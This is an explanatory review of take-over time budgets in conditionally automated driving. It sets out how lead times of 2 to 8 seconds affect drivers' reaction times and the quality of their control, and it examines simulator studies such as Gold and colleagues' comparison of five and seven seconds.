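# Take-over time budgets in automated driving: how lead time affects reaction speed and the quality of control

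## What a take-over is and how its timing and quality are measured

A take-over is the return of control from an automated car to the driver. It becomes necessary when the car's system cannot handle a situation, such as the end of the motorway, a sensor failure or a wreck blocking the lane. Some automated cars allow the driver to read or watch a film until a take-over is needed, so the system has to alert the driver some seconds beforehand. Those seconds are called the time budget, or lead time.

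Car makers and regulators need to know how long the time budget should be. A longer budget lets the driver look around before choosing a manoeuvre, but it requires the car to detect the problem from further away. Drivers who get more time also respond later, which uses up part of the gain. Research has grown steeply since about 2010. Most of it uses driving simulators, where a driver can meet a blocked lane at motorway speed without danger.

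### Why Level 3 cars recall the driver

SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver "must constantly supervise" it. At Level 3 the car also watches the road, and SAE tells the driver, "When the feature requests, you must drive." According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group of car makers, the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise a Level 3 feature while it is on, but a licensed driver must always be available to resume driving.

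The time budget matters most at Level 3 because only that level lets drivers turn to another task while still requiring them to take back control when needed. A Level 2 driver should already know what is on the road when something goes wrong. McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers*, describe that driver as an immediate fallback, ready to act with little notice. A Level 4 car does not rely on a driver as its fallback.

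Handing control back to the driver on request works only if the system detects its own limits in time. *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance* (Gold, 2016), a doctoral thesis from Munich, treats this as part of the definition of "highly automated driving", the German term for roughly what SAE calls Level 3. If the system fails without detecting the failure, it issues no take-over request, and the driver has no time budget.

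### One take-over from start to finish

A take-over begins with the take-over request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene". A driver absorbed in a non-driving task (anything the driver does while the car drives itself) may not be looking at the dashboard, so most systems add a sound to the warning light.

The eyes usually move first, from the task to the road, and the hands follow to the steering wheel. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015), in *What determines the take-over time?*, timed these steps in a moving simulator. They analysed 89 drivers who had been typing or searching the internet on the car's central display when a broken-down vehicle appeared in their lane. On average, they looked at the road after 0.69 s and touched the wheel after 1.14 s. Gold quotes longer times for a different set-up, with about 1.1 s for the eyes and more than 2 s for the hands after a task in the centre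 console.

Meanwhile, the driver has to notice the relevant vehicles, understand the situation and choose between braking and steering. Situation awareness is researchers' term for the driver's knowledge of the surroundings and of what will happen next. These mental steps overlap with the movements of the hands and feet, so the response time depends on whichever process finishes last rather than on the sum of their durations.

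Zeeb and colleagues argue that how quickly a driver takes over normally depends on thinking rather than movement. Their drivers all reached the wheel at about the same time, but those who had taken the longest looks away from the road braked at 2.31 s on average, against 1.63 s for those who had taken the shortest. The drivers' task needed only a rotary knob, though, and McDonald and colleagues point out that someone who is eating may decide on a manoeuvre before having a hand free to carry it out.

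The driver then makes the first deliberate steering or braking input and carries out the manoeuvre, watching how the car reacts and correcting. The last step, stable driving, has no clear starting point. Wintersberger, Green and Riener (2017), in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, therefore distinguish a "sufficient" handover, when the driver is physically able to drive, from a "full" one, when the driver has also regained situation awareness and their driving is fit for the road. Most experiments stop timing at the sufficient stage.

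### Time budget, take-over time and take-over buffer

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), the most recent review of the subject, defines the *time budget* as the time from the take-over request to the critical event, assuming the car keeps its current speed and lane.

The time budget depends on whether it is calculated at constant speed or includes the system's braking, as an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues shows. Their automated car drove at 120 km/h, 2.5, 3.0 or 3.5 s behind another vehicle, which swerved away 50 m before an obstacle. At constant speed, this left 4.0, 4.5 or 5.0 s to impact. But the system began to brake gently, at 2.5 m/s², at the moment of the take-over request, which extended the time to 4.9, 5.7 or 6.6 s. Anyone comparing this experiment with one in which the car holds its speed has to choose between the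 two sets of figures.

The *take-over time* runs from the same request to the driver's first deliberate input. According to Liang and colleagues, an ISO standard ends the interval at "the start of manual driving". Researchers interpret this in two ways. Some end the interval when the driver is physically ready, with hands on the wheel or a finger on the button that switches the automation off. Others, including Liang and colleagues, end it when the driver consciously controls the car. For the drivers Zeeb and colleagues observed, the first definition would give 1.14 s and the second roughly 2 s.

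Most researchers count a driver's input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of its travel, whichever comes first. This threshold goes back to Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back*. They reasoned that smaller steering movements only steady the car and that lighter pressure on the pedal hardly slows it.

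Studies use different steering and braking thresholds to decide when a driver has taken over. Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers and found steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and braking thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. A low threshold can be crossed when the driver merely grips the wheel, while a high one is crossed only when the manoeuvre is well under way, so the same drivers would get different take-over times.

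The size of the difference depends on the situation. Gold considers the delay added by the 2-degree and 10% limits negligible, at a few milliseconds against take-over times of 2 to 4 s. That is plausible when a driver steers sharply to avoid a wreck, but much less so when the driver only has to keep the car in its lane, because control then passes over gradually. Gold doubts whether the limits suit real roads. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of real-road data, counts steering as active once the wheel turns faster than 2 degrees per second, a limit on speed rather than angle.

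Some of the disagreement comes from what counts as a response. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies and counted button presses as responses, along with braking and steering. A driver can press a button without having decided on a manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues use a separate name for the time until the automation switches off. Of the papers they reviewed, 30 reported this time and 25 reported the time to a first manoeuvre.

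What remains of the budget once the driver has responded is the *take-over buffer*:

take-over buffer = time budget − take-over time

With a budget of 7 s and a first input after 3 s, the driver has 4 s left to brake or change lanes. Gold and colleagues called this the "remaining action time" in their comparison of five- and seven-second budgets. Engineers can also set this buffer in advance and add it to a predicted take-over time, an idea that *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) traces to work by Marberger and colleagues in 2017. In both cases the budget is the take-over time plus the buffer, but a planned buffer depends on a guess about when the driver will respond.

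An average buffer can also mislead, because most take-over times are fairly short but some drivers need far longer than an average of, say, 3 s. Wintersberger and colleagues argue that the slowest drivers or a high percentile may matter more for safety than the mean.

### What happens when the budget runs out

Two budgets of ten seconds can mean different things, depending on what happens when the time runs out. In many experiments the budget ends in a collision, typically with a stationary vehicle in the car's lane, so a driver who does nothing will crash unless the system steps in. In others it ends at a limit of the system, such as a stretch without lane markings or the motorway exit where the automation stops working. A driver who misses that deadline may drift out of the lane, or the car may start a "minimal risk manoeuvre", an emergency routine such as slowing to a stop. In these cases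 there may be no immediate danger when the request sounds. The budget is therefore sometimes a time to collision and sometimes a time to crossing the lane line, as McDonald and colleagues note, and some researchers add a few seconds of advance warning.

The cause of the request also largely determines how much notice is possible. Urgency here means how soon harm would follow if the driver did nothing. Gold rates a motorway exit or a roadworks zone stored in the map as low in time pressure, because its location is known long beforehand. Losing one sensor is moderately urgent. Losing several at once is highly urgent, since the car may have to drive for a few seconds on its last available information about the road. An obstacle detected by the car's own sensors is also highly urgent. Liang and colleagues, adapting a scheme from Zhang and colleagues, call a take-over highly urgent when a collision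 is at most 8 s away, and low in urgency when no collision is foreseeable or at least 15 s remain.

For an obstacle on the road, seconds have to become metres. A car at 120 km/h covers 33.3 m every second, so a budget of 10 s needs a third of a kilometre of warning:

| Speed | 5 s | 7 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 83 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 120 km/h | 167 m | 233 m | 333 m |
| 130 km/h | 181 m | 253 m | 361 m |

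The sensors must cover this distance and recognise what they detect. In 2016 Gold put the reach of stereo cameras at 40 to 100 m, long-range radar at about 150 m and the best laser scanners at 200 m. A car at 120 km/h covers 200 m in 6 s, so with that equipment it could offer 7 s for an unexpected obstacle only by driving more slowly or by receiving information from a map or another vehicle. A longer-range sensor would not help when the view is blocked, as in the simulator study by Zeeb and colleagues, where the vehicle ahead hid the obstacle until the last moment.

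### Measures of take-over quality

A fast response can still be a poor one, so researchers also measure how safely and smoothly the driver then controls the car. They have not agreed on how to measure this. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators and warn that studies using different ones can reach opposite conclusions about the same question.

The commonest safety measure is the *minimum time to collision*. At any instant, the time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing in on it:

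time to collision = distance / (speed of car − speed of obstacle)

Time to collision equals the time budget at the moment of the request, if the budget is measured to a collision. It then normally falls until the driver brakes or leaves the lane. The lowest value reached is the minimum time to collision, and a value of zero means a crash. The formula assumes that both speeds stay constant, so it has to be corrected when the vehicle ahead is braking.

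A long minimum time to collision indicates a good take-over only if the driver did not achieve it by braking. For example, two drivers at 120 km/h might each be 7 s from a stationary car. One moves smoothly into the next lane and is clear after 5 s, with a minimum time to collision of 2 s. The other starts braking after 2 s at 8 m/s², close to an emergency stop. That driver's minimum is 5 s, which is a much better score, but the car halts 97 m short of the obstacle in a live motorway lane. Gold and colleagues object to needless hard braking because it endangers the vehicles behind, and Liang and colleagues cite the further complaint that it is unpleasant for the driver.

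*Maximum resultant acceleration* catches what the two drivers did differently. It is the peak, over the whole manoeuvre, of braking and sideways acceleration combined:

resultant acceleration = √(braking² + sideways²)

Braking at 6 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² gives a resultant acceleration of 7.2 m/s². (Cao and colleagues call this quantity a geometric mean, but a geometric mean would be zero for a driver who braked hard in a straight line.) The two components are combined because a tyre has limited grip to share between them, and the car becomes unstable near that limit. Gold and colleagues therefore express the result as a share of the maximum available. The measure's weakness is that a high value can reflect a good decision, when full braking is the only way to avoid a crash. Simulated accelerations may also differ from those of a real car.

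*Jerk* is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³, and indicates how rough the ride feels. Stamping on the brake produces much more jerk than building up to the same deceleration gradually. Jerk does not account for other vehicles, so a driver could keep it low and still roll into an obstacle.

When no obstacle threatens, researchers look at how well the driver holds the lane. The usual measure of *lane deviation* is the standard deviation of the car's sideways position *y* over *n* samples:

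lane deviation = √( Σ(y − mean y)² / (n − 1) )

The standard deviation of lateral position is high when a car weaves. It is close to zero when a car stays steadily near the lane edge, because it measures deviation from the car's own average position, not from the lane centre. A planned lane change raises it even if the driver carries it out flawlessly.

*Collisions*, reported as a share of all take-overs, seem the least ambiguous measure, but they don't distinguish a driver who narrowly avoids a crash from one who was never in danger. The collision rate also depends heavily on how difficult the experimenters make the situation. Zeeb and colleagues deliberately set up one that not every driver could manage, with a convoy filling the left lane. Only two drivers hit the broken-down vehicle. All the other crashes were with cars in the left lane. A time to collision calculated only for the obstacle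 would not have captured those crashes.

A driver who has just looked up from a tablet does not know what traffic is behind. If the driver swerves into the next lane without looking and it happens to be empty, none of the other measures will show the mistake. Gold and colleagues therefore recorded *mirror and shoulder checks* before lane changes, as well as use of the turn signal. Eye tracking only records where the eyes pointed, though, and drivers can look straight at another vehicle and fail to notice it.

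## The experiment that compared five and seven seconds

Engineers at the Technical University of Munich and BMW set out to measure how much notice a distracted driver needs to take over comfortably. *Übernahmezeiten beim hochautomatisierten Fahren* ("Take-over times in highly automated driving"; Damböck, Farid and colleagues, 2012) describes how they gave 32 drivers time budgets of 4, 6 and 8 s in a fixed-base simulator.

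To test the hardest case, the researchers chose a non-driving task that occupied the driver's eyes, hands and mind at once. Each driver held a game controller in both hands and used it to chase a target moving at random across a laptop screen beside them. Their pay depended on how well they did. When the warning tone sounded, they had to put the controller down before they could steer. The car kept driving itself at 100 km/h until the driver took over or the time budget ran out.

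The drivers faced three situations. In the easiest, the lane markings vanished on a bend and they only had to keep the car on the road. In another, the right lane ended and they had to merge into a 4 s gap in the traffic alongside. In the hardest, the road split into three and they had to follow a sign to move left or right before the solid lines began. Every driver faced each situation with all three budgets, and once more while driving manually with no other task.

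Nobody failed on the bend, even with 4 s. The two lane changes were much harder, as the number of drivers who made an error shows:

| Drivers with an error (of 32) | 4 s | 6 s | 8 s | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right lane ends | 27 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Road splits | 25 | 16 | 9 | 4 |

Drivers made significantly more errors with 4 s and 6 s than in manual driving. With 8 s the difference was no longer significant, and Damböck and colleagues concluded that drivers needed 8 s to do as well as they did manually. This slightly overstates the case for 8 s, because drivers still made more than twice as many errors as in manual driving (nine against four), and 32 drivers are too few to tell a gap of that size from chance.

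The answer also depends on what counts as an error. Damböck and colleagues counted a lane change as an error if it started too late, but none of the 27 late drivers in the 4 s condition hit the barrier or the cones. When they looked only at whether drivers at the split had changed lanes in the right direction, 6 s was no worse than manual driving. Zeeb and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing no difference from manual driving at 6 to 8 s, which is true only by this looser measure.

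The comfort ratings also supported 6 s. Drivers rated each take-over from −3 (stressful) to +3 (comfortable), and at the split the average rose from −2.09 with 4 s to −0.59 with 6 s and −0.16 with 8 s. Only the increase from 4 to 6 s was significant. The experimenters had told drivers to take over as comfortably as they could and to avoid emergency manoeuvres, so the results reflect how much time people like to take. A driver in a hurry could probably manage with less.

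Gold later pointed out that Damböck and colleagues had scored each take-over as a success or a failure, without measuring acceleration or time to collision. A driver who swerved into the next lane just in time therefore got the same score as one who changed lanes gently.

### The design of the 2013 experiment

In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues set out to measure the manoeuvre itself. They tested 32 BMW employees (average age 27.6, 24 of them men) in BMW's moving simulator. The automated car drove at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it prompted them to take over.

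The non-driving task was the Surrogate Reference Task, a standardised visual search test, which appeared for 30 s at a time with one-minute breaks. A graph of the running score made the task more absorbing. Half the drivers did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console. The position made no significant difference, so Gold and colleagues pooled the two groups.

After about 14 minutes, while the driver was busy searching, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash in the right lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. The crash was either 5 s or 7 s away. There was no other traffic in the middle lane, so the driver could stop or change lanes.

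The vehicle ahead was meant to hide the crash so that drivers who glanced up early would not gain extra seconds. Eye tracking showed that four drivers noticed the crash anyway and paid closer attention to the road. Gold and colleagues excluded them, leaving 15 drivers in the five-second group and 13 in the seven-second group.

Each driver took over only once, with one budget. Damböck and colleagues had put every driver through every condition, which makes better use of a small sample but gives people practice. Gold and Bengler (2014) found in *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* that drivers reacted faster and better the second time they met a similar hazard, even when it looked different. Using separate groups removes this practice effect, but a few unusually quick or nervous people in one group can create a difference that looks like an effect of the budget.

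A further 17 employees drove the same route manually, with no search task and no warning sound. The experimenters timed the swerve of the vehicle ahead so that these drivers also had 5 or 7 s to respond. Motion sickness and technical faults reduced the group to 13 drivers, five with 5 s and eight with 7 s.

### Where the two extra seconds went

Drivers given 7 s did everything later than those given 5 s. The averages below combine results from *Take over!* with two figures that Zeeb and colleagues quote from the same work, for the first look at the road and the first touch of the wheel. The average for the first input of either kind comes from *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, a follow-up by the same team, Gold, Damböck and colleagues.

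| Average for automated drivers | 5 s budget | 7 s budget | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | +0.2 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | +0.3 s |
| First braking input | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | +1.04 s |
| First steering input | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | +1.38 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s | +0.79 s |
| Take-over buffer | 2.90 s | 4.11 s | +1.21 s |

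The first input of either kind is the take-over time, so the two extra seconds divide like this:

2.00 s of extra budget = 0.79 s of later response + 1.21 s of extra buffer

With seven seconds instead of five, drivers spent about 40% of the extra time before starting the manoeuvre and kept about 60% for carrying it out. Their eyes reached the road 0.2 s later and their hands reached the wheel 0.3 s later. They then took about 1.1 s instead of 0.6 s to make a deliberate input. Most of the delay came when they were already looking at the road with their hands on the wheel, which fits Gold's interpretation that they used the time to assess the situation.

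At 120 km/h, the extra 1.21 s of buffer adds 40 m. A driver who responded at the average moment had 97 m left with the shorter budget and 137 m with the longer one. Stopping requires steady braking at 5.7 m/s² within 97 m and 4.1 m/s² within 137 m. A lane change requires less acceleration. Moving a car 3.5 m sideways in one smooth movement over the whole buffer takes a peak of roughly 2.6 m/s² with 2.90 s and 1.3 m/s² with 4.11 s. Five seconds was therefore physically enough for an average driver to change lanes calmly if they started steering at once.

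The timing of the first steering input varied more between drivers with the longer budget, with the standard deviation doubling from 0.66 to 1.33 s. A driver in the seven-second group who steered one standard deviation later than average, without braking first, would have had 2.0 s left, which is less than the average driver had left with a five-second budget.

### Testing the claim that faster reactions are worse

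Gold and colleagues conclude that drivers with less time decide and react more quickly but generally perform worse. The evidence that they are faster is good. Drivers with 5 s braked about a second earlier than those with 7 s. This gap is well above the standard deviations of 0.34 and 0.66 s, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with groups this small.

Acceleration is much weaker evidence for the claim about quality. Peak resultant acceleration averaged 6.81 m/s² with 5 s and 5.67 m/s² with 7 s. The difference is in the expected direction, but its p-value was 0.419. If the budget had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about four times in ten. Drivers varied widely, with standard deviations of 3.29 and 3.94 m/s². The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 4.0 m/s² higher with the 5 s budget to 1.7 m/s² lower. Detecting a true difference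 of 1.14 m/s² reliably would have taken roughly 160 drivers in each group.

With 7 s, more drivers simply steered around the crash and fewer braked than with 5 s. Gold and colleagues treat braking as a sign that time was short, because drivers slow down to gain time when they have not yet decided what to do or cannot yet change lanes. By that standard, 7 s was also too short, since most drivers in both groups braked.

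Whether braking is worse is debatable. The middle lane was free in this experiment, so changing lanes was better than stopping on a motorway, but only a driver who had checked could know that the lane was free. For someone who had been looking at a tablet, slowing down first was arguably more prudent than swerving without checking.

The clearest failures were in the five-second group, where three of the 15 drivers were overwhelmed and made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Gold and colleagues mention no such case in the seven-second group. But the numbers are small, and if the time budget made no difference, all three such drivers would still be in the five-second group by chance about one time in seven.

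Drivers with the shorter budget also checked their mirrors and looked over their shoulders less often. When changing lanes, drivers in both groups used the side mirror and the turn signal fairly often, but only a few used the rear-view mirror. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder to check the blind spot, and Gold and colleagues warn that a car there could have led to accidents with either budget. They counted only drivers who moved into the middle lane, so this comparison rests on even fewer people than the others, and they give no significance test for it.

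These signs are consistent, but none would be convincing alone. The error counts from Damböck and colleagues are firmer evidence that a shorter budget harms the manoeuvre, because the same 32 people drove with each budget and the differences were large. *Take over!* adds detail on how drivers use their time, but it is weak evidence of how much worse 5 s is than 7 s.

### Why seven seconds did not match manual driving

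Peak acceleration differed far more between automated and manual driving than between the two time budgets. Manual drivers averaged a peak of 2.89 m/s² with 5 s and 1.78 m/s² with 7 s. The automated groups' peaks were more than twice as high with 5 s and about three times as high with 7 s. Both differences between automated and manual driving were significant (p = 0.021 and p = 0.013) despite the small groups. Manual drivers almost never braked, and two of those with 7 s moved across two lanes to keep as far from the crash as possible.

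Lack of time does not fully explain this. The manual drivers with a five-second budget responded after 1.23 s on average, which left them about 3.8 s. The drivers using automation with a seven-second budget had 4.1 s left and still reached almost double the manual drivers' acceleration. Gold and colleagues infer that two additional seconds cannot fully make up for having to get oriented. A manual driver has been following the traffic and roughly knows whether the next lane is free. Someone looking up from a search task has to work that out while already handling the car.

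The average response of 1.23 s depends heavily on leaving out one manual driver, who had started to change lanes 3.7 s before the crash came into view. Including that driver lowers the average to 0.24 s. The published averages imply that only four drivers remained after the exclusion.

The follow-up experiment gives some further support. The car asked drivers to start watching the road 6 s before a possible hazard, and the hazard developed two seconds later, when a pedestrian stepped towards the lane or a compressor rolled into it. Drivers who intervened did so 2.11 s after the danger appeared, compared with 1.70 s for manual drivers, and they used more of the available grip. Two seconds of watching was not enough for them to match manual drivers. The 32 drivers match the sample in *Take over!* exactly in age range, sex and simulator experience, so they were probably the same people and the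 result is not an independent confirmation.

The manual drivers had no search task, so the experiment compares attentive manual driving with distracted automated driving and cannot separate the effect of automation from that of the tablet task. The manual drivers also had no warning tone, which would probably have made them respond even faster. If so, the real gap in response time is larger than the one Gold and colleagues measured.

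### How seven seconds became the usual budget

These results do not show that 7 s is enough. Gold and Bengler thought that they, along with the results of Damböck and colleagues, suggested budgets of more than 7 s for visually distracted drivers. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* also supports a longer budget, with later evidence that safety and comfort were best at take-over buffers of about 5 to 6 s, compared with the seven-second group's 4.1 s.

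Seven seconds nevertheless became the standard, partly through Gold's own later work. His experiments on traffic density and drivers' age used 7 s throughout, as did one comparing visual with purely mental tasks, while another comparison of tasks used 7.8 s. Measuring how traffic affects a take-over requires a constant time budget, and 7 s was a sensible choice because drivers in earlier experiments could mostly cope with it under pressure. Using the same budget also makes results from different experiments easier to compare.

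De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021) are more critical in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*. They trace this style of experiment to *Take over!*, which had 525 citations by then, and call 7 s the most commonly studied budget. In their view, budgets of 5 to 7 s persist because they suit researchers. A shorter budget makes some participants crash, which spoils the data, while a longer one produces slow, widely scattered responses that hide the effect of whatever the experimenter is varying. Budgets of 5 to 7 s give drivers an exciting task that they can usually manage.

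De Winter and colleagues also ask what kind of car would give such a warning. A car that could reliably detect an obstacle 7 s ahead at 120 km/h should be able to brake or steer around it by itself. If the cause is a motorway exit or roadworks already on the map, the car could give 20 s or more of warning. They admit that they had joined in this research enthusiastically, and they object to unexplained choices more than to the number. They want researchers who use 5 or 7 s to say which sensors would make that warning possible, or to state that the experiment represents a rare emergency.

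The habit has persisted even in work meant to calculate better budgets. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* compares a fixed budget of 7 s with variable ones of 6, 5 and 4 s. Its longest budget is therefore the one that Gold and Bengler had judged too short for distracted drivers.

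## Other comparisons between two and eight seconds

The groups in *Take over!* were too small to show reliably whether drivers handle the car better with 7 s than with 5 s. Researchers in several other laboratories have since compared similar budgets, usually with more take-overs per driver. Most found that drivers drove more gently with the longer budget. Their results differ much more on whether drivers respond later when they have more time.

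### Four against seven seconds with 80 drivers

For *Evaluating Effects of Cognitive Load, Takeover Request Lead Time, and Traffic Density*, Du, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested 80 students at the University of Michigan in a fixed-base simulator. Each student took over eight times, four with a budget of 4 s and four with 7 s, which gave 640 take-overs.

While the car drove itself, the students played a memory game on a tablet. They had to say whether each new pattern matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The ten best players earned an extra $20. After about 90 s a voice said "Takeover", and the automation switched off at the same moment. The experimenters had told the students to take over immediately. The game kept running, so the students had to stop it themselves.

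Four of the eight situations required a lane change, for instance around a cyclist or roadworks. In the other four, such as a sensor error on a curve, the driver only had to stay in the lane. Heavy traffic in earlier experiments had usually filled the neighbouring lanes, so it also kept the driver from changing lanes. Du and colleagues separated the effect of traffic density from that of a blocked lane by using either no other vehicles or 15 per kilometre, all in the oncoming lanes, so that the lane beside the driver was always free.

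Averaged over the four combinations of traffic and memory load, the students took over in 2.25 s with the 4 s budget and 2.29 s with the 7 s budget. This difference was not statistically significant (F = 0.30, p = 0.59). They also looked at the road about equally quickly, after 1.10 s and 1.17 s respectively.

The driving did change, with peak resultant acceleration falling from 3.4 to 2.5 m/s² (p < 0.001) and peak jerk from 42 to 30 m/s³ (p = 0.02). In the four situations with a lane change, the minimum time to collision rose from 1.3 to 3.0 s (p < 0.001). The students also felt readier to take over, rating their readiness at 76 out of 100 on average, up from 70. These ratings are a weak indicator of how well any one person drove, since their correlation with minimum time to collision was only 0.19.

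With 640 take-overs, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gentler driving, although it was in *Take over!*. But the Michigan drivers were young and kept to a 35 mph (56 km/h) speed limit, less than half the speed in the earlier experiment. They also drove in a fixed-base simulator, which doesn't move, so they could not feel how hard they were braking.

Memory load and oncoming traffic had less effect. The harder memory game made drivers feel less ready but did not change their take-over time. Oncoming traffic shortened the minimum time to collision, which Du and colleagues attribute to slower decisions. Drivers in heavy traffic began to respond no later than the others, so any such delay came after their first input.

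### What the arithmetic explains

Most drivers would have a higher minimum time to collision with a longer budget even if they drove no better, although the rise looks like the most impressive result. If a driver always responds after 2.3 s, the take-over buffer is 1.7 s with a budget of 4 s and 4.7 s with a budget of 7 s.

The driver with the longer budget starts the manoeuvre with 3.0 s more to spare, simply because the obstacle was further away when the request sounded. If both drivers then steer out of the lane in exactly the same way without braking, each loses the same amount of time before getting clear:

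minimum time to collision = take-over buffer − time needed to leave the lane

If leaving the lane takes 1 s, the minimum time to collision is 0.7 s with the shorter budget and 3.7 s with the longer one, still a difference of 3.0 s. Braking makes the difference larger because a slower car takes longer to cover the extra distance. If the students had driven the same way with both budgets, the minimum should therefore have risen by at least 3.0 s in this experiment. It rose by about 1.7 s, so they spent part of the extra time still heading for the obstacle.

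The larger margin is still safer, although it cannot show that drivers controlled the car better. A driver who passes an obstacle with 3 s to spare is better protected against a slow response or a mistake than one with 1.3 s. Du and colleagues also left the minimum time to collision blank whenever a driver crashed or ran off the road. If crashes and road departures were more common with 4 s, the averages understate the benefit of the longer budget.

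Acceleration and jerk are better evidence, because an identical manoeuvre would produce identical values with either budget. Lower values therefore mean that drivers did something differently. The extra distance allows gentler braking. At 56 km/h, stopping with 1.7 s left requires steady braking at 4.6 m/s², but with 4.7 s left it requires only 1.7 m/s². The students could still have braked hard with the longer budget, but on average they drove more gently. The evidence from jerk is weaker than that from acceleration, because Du and colleagues did not filter out the numerical noise that jerk calculations produce.

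### Results from four to eight seconds elsewhere

Huang and Pitts (2022) also compared 4 s with 7 s in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, but at 60 mph (97 km/h) and with 24 students who each took over 28 times. The car drove in the middle of three lanes behind another vehicle, which stopped suddenly at roadworks. The students had been playing a spot-the-difference game and calling out their answers, with their hands in their laps. A light, sound, vibration or combination of these then indicated which lane to move into.

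Drivers responded after 1.749 s with the shorter budget and 1.789 s with the longer one. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.034), but 0.04 s is too small to matter in practice, since the car covers only about a metre in that time. The difference reached significance because every driver contributed 14 take-overs with each budget, which averages out most of the noise. The time until the car began to change lanes was practically the same, at 2.90 and 2.91 s.

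Peak acceleration fell by 5%, from 11.23 to 10.67 m/s² (p = 0.007). Those values are higher than ordinary tyres can normally deliver, even on a dry road, probably because of how Huang and Pitts calculated them. They combined the highest braking value with the highest sideways value, even if the two occurred at different moments. A driver who brakes hard and then swerves therefore gets a higher value than the car's actual peak acceleration. Their figures can be compared with each other but not with those from Michigan.

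In Clark and Feng (2017), *Age differences in the takeover of vehicle control and engagement*, drivers had no set task and could use their phones, talk or do nothing. The study had 17 younger drivers, aged 18 to 35, and 18 older drivers, aged 62 to 81, and each took over 12 times. The detailed figures come from Clark's master's thesis, *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation*, on which the article is based.

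The intervals of 4.5 and 7.5 s ended when the automation switched off. The roadworks that were the reason for the request began 122 m further on, which adds about 6 s at the car's speed of 72 km/h. Drivers therefore had about 10.5 and 13.5 s before the roadworks, so the situation was much less urgent than if the roadworks had been 4.5 or 7.5 s away.

Drivers put a hand or foot back on the controls after 2.07 s with the shorter interval and 1.91 s with the longer one, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.32). Older drivers responded sooner with the longer interval, after 1.50 s instead of 2.09 s (p = 0.007), while younger drivers took slightly longer, 2.32 s instead of 2.05 s, which could be chance. It is hard to see why more notice would make anyone respond sooner. The comparison included 16 older drivers, so the finding needs repeating before anyone bases a warning design on it.

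With the longer interval, drivers braked more gently and lost less speed. They averaged 60 km/h in the stretch before the roadworks, compared with 56 km/h with the shorter interval. But their lane position varied about a fifth more (p < 0.001). Clark concludes that the longer interval made the transition smoother, which is true of speed and braking but not of lane keeping.

Two other comparisons found a clearer delay with the longer budget. *Manual takeover after highly automated driving* (Dogan, Yousfi and colleagues, 2021) tested budgets of 4 and 8 s. According to figures collected by Liang and colleagues, drivers at 110 km/h responded after 2.28 s with the shorter budget and 2.80 s with the longer one. The same collection includes a 2023 experiment by Shahini and colleagues at 64 km/h, in which drivers responded after 2.05 s with a 5 s budget and 2.45 s with an 8 s budget.

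### Five against seven seconds again

Two experiments repeated the comparison from *Take over!*. In *Time Required for Take-over from Automated to Manual Driving*, Ito, Takata and Oosawa (2016) asked drivers to take over on a simulated motorway when the system found an object ahead. Some had their hands on the wheel and some did not, and the distraction was either weak or strong. All of them took over properly even with 5 s. Five seconds can therefore be enough to get through the situation, but a pass-or-fail result does not show whether drivers took over more smoothly with 7 s.

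*Assessing the Effects of Modalities of Takeover Request, Lead Time* (2023), from Tongji University in Shanghai, describes an experiment in which 46 drivers aged 22 to 53 held a phone and answered questions about a video while the car drove at 100 km/h. An obstacle then appeared in their lane. Each driver faced this situation eight times, with a lead time of 5 or 7 s, in light or heavy traffic, and with either a sound alone or a sound and a red text warning.

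Drivers took hold of the wheel after 1.55 s with a 5 s budget and after 1.80 s with a 7 s budget (p = 0.031). They also changed lanes more slowly with the 7 s budget. In heavy traffic with the 5 s budget, their average speed dropped to about 22 km/h, while in the other conditions it stayed around 50 to 60 km/h.

The risk of a collision fell only when drivers had 7 s and also received the text warning. With 5 s, the text made no difference, presumably because drivers had no time to read it. The researchers calculated risk by adding up the time a driver spent too close to an obstacle or lane edge, weighted by how close the driver was. The paper contradicts itself on whether braking was smoother with 5 or 7 s, so its braking results are inconclusive.

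### How short is too short

A 2015 experiment at Stanford University gave drivers 2, 5 or 8 s between the handover of control and a curve, with nine drivers in each group. The 27 drivers had no other task, and most of them watched the road while the car drove. After about ten minutes, a voice announced "Emergency, automation off" and the car immediately handed over control at 45 mph (72 km/h). An excavator blocked the right lane in the curve, and traffic cones marked the way past.

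Three of the nine drivers given 2 s failed. One left the road, one drove into the oncoming lanes and one hit the excavator. Nobody given 5 or 8 s failed. With 2 s, the car was only 40 m from the lane closure. To stop in time, a driver who needed 1 s to respond would have had to brake at about 10 m/s², around the limit of good tyres, so steering was the only realistic option.

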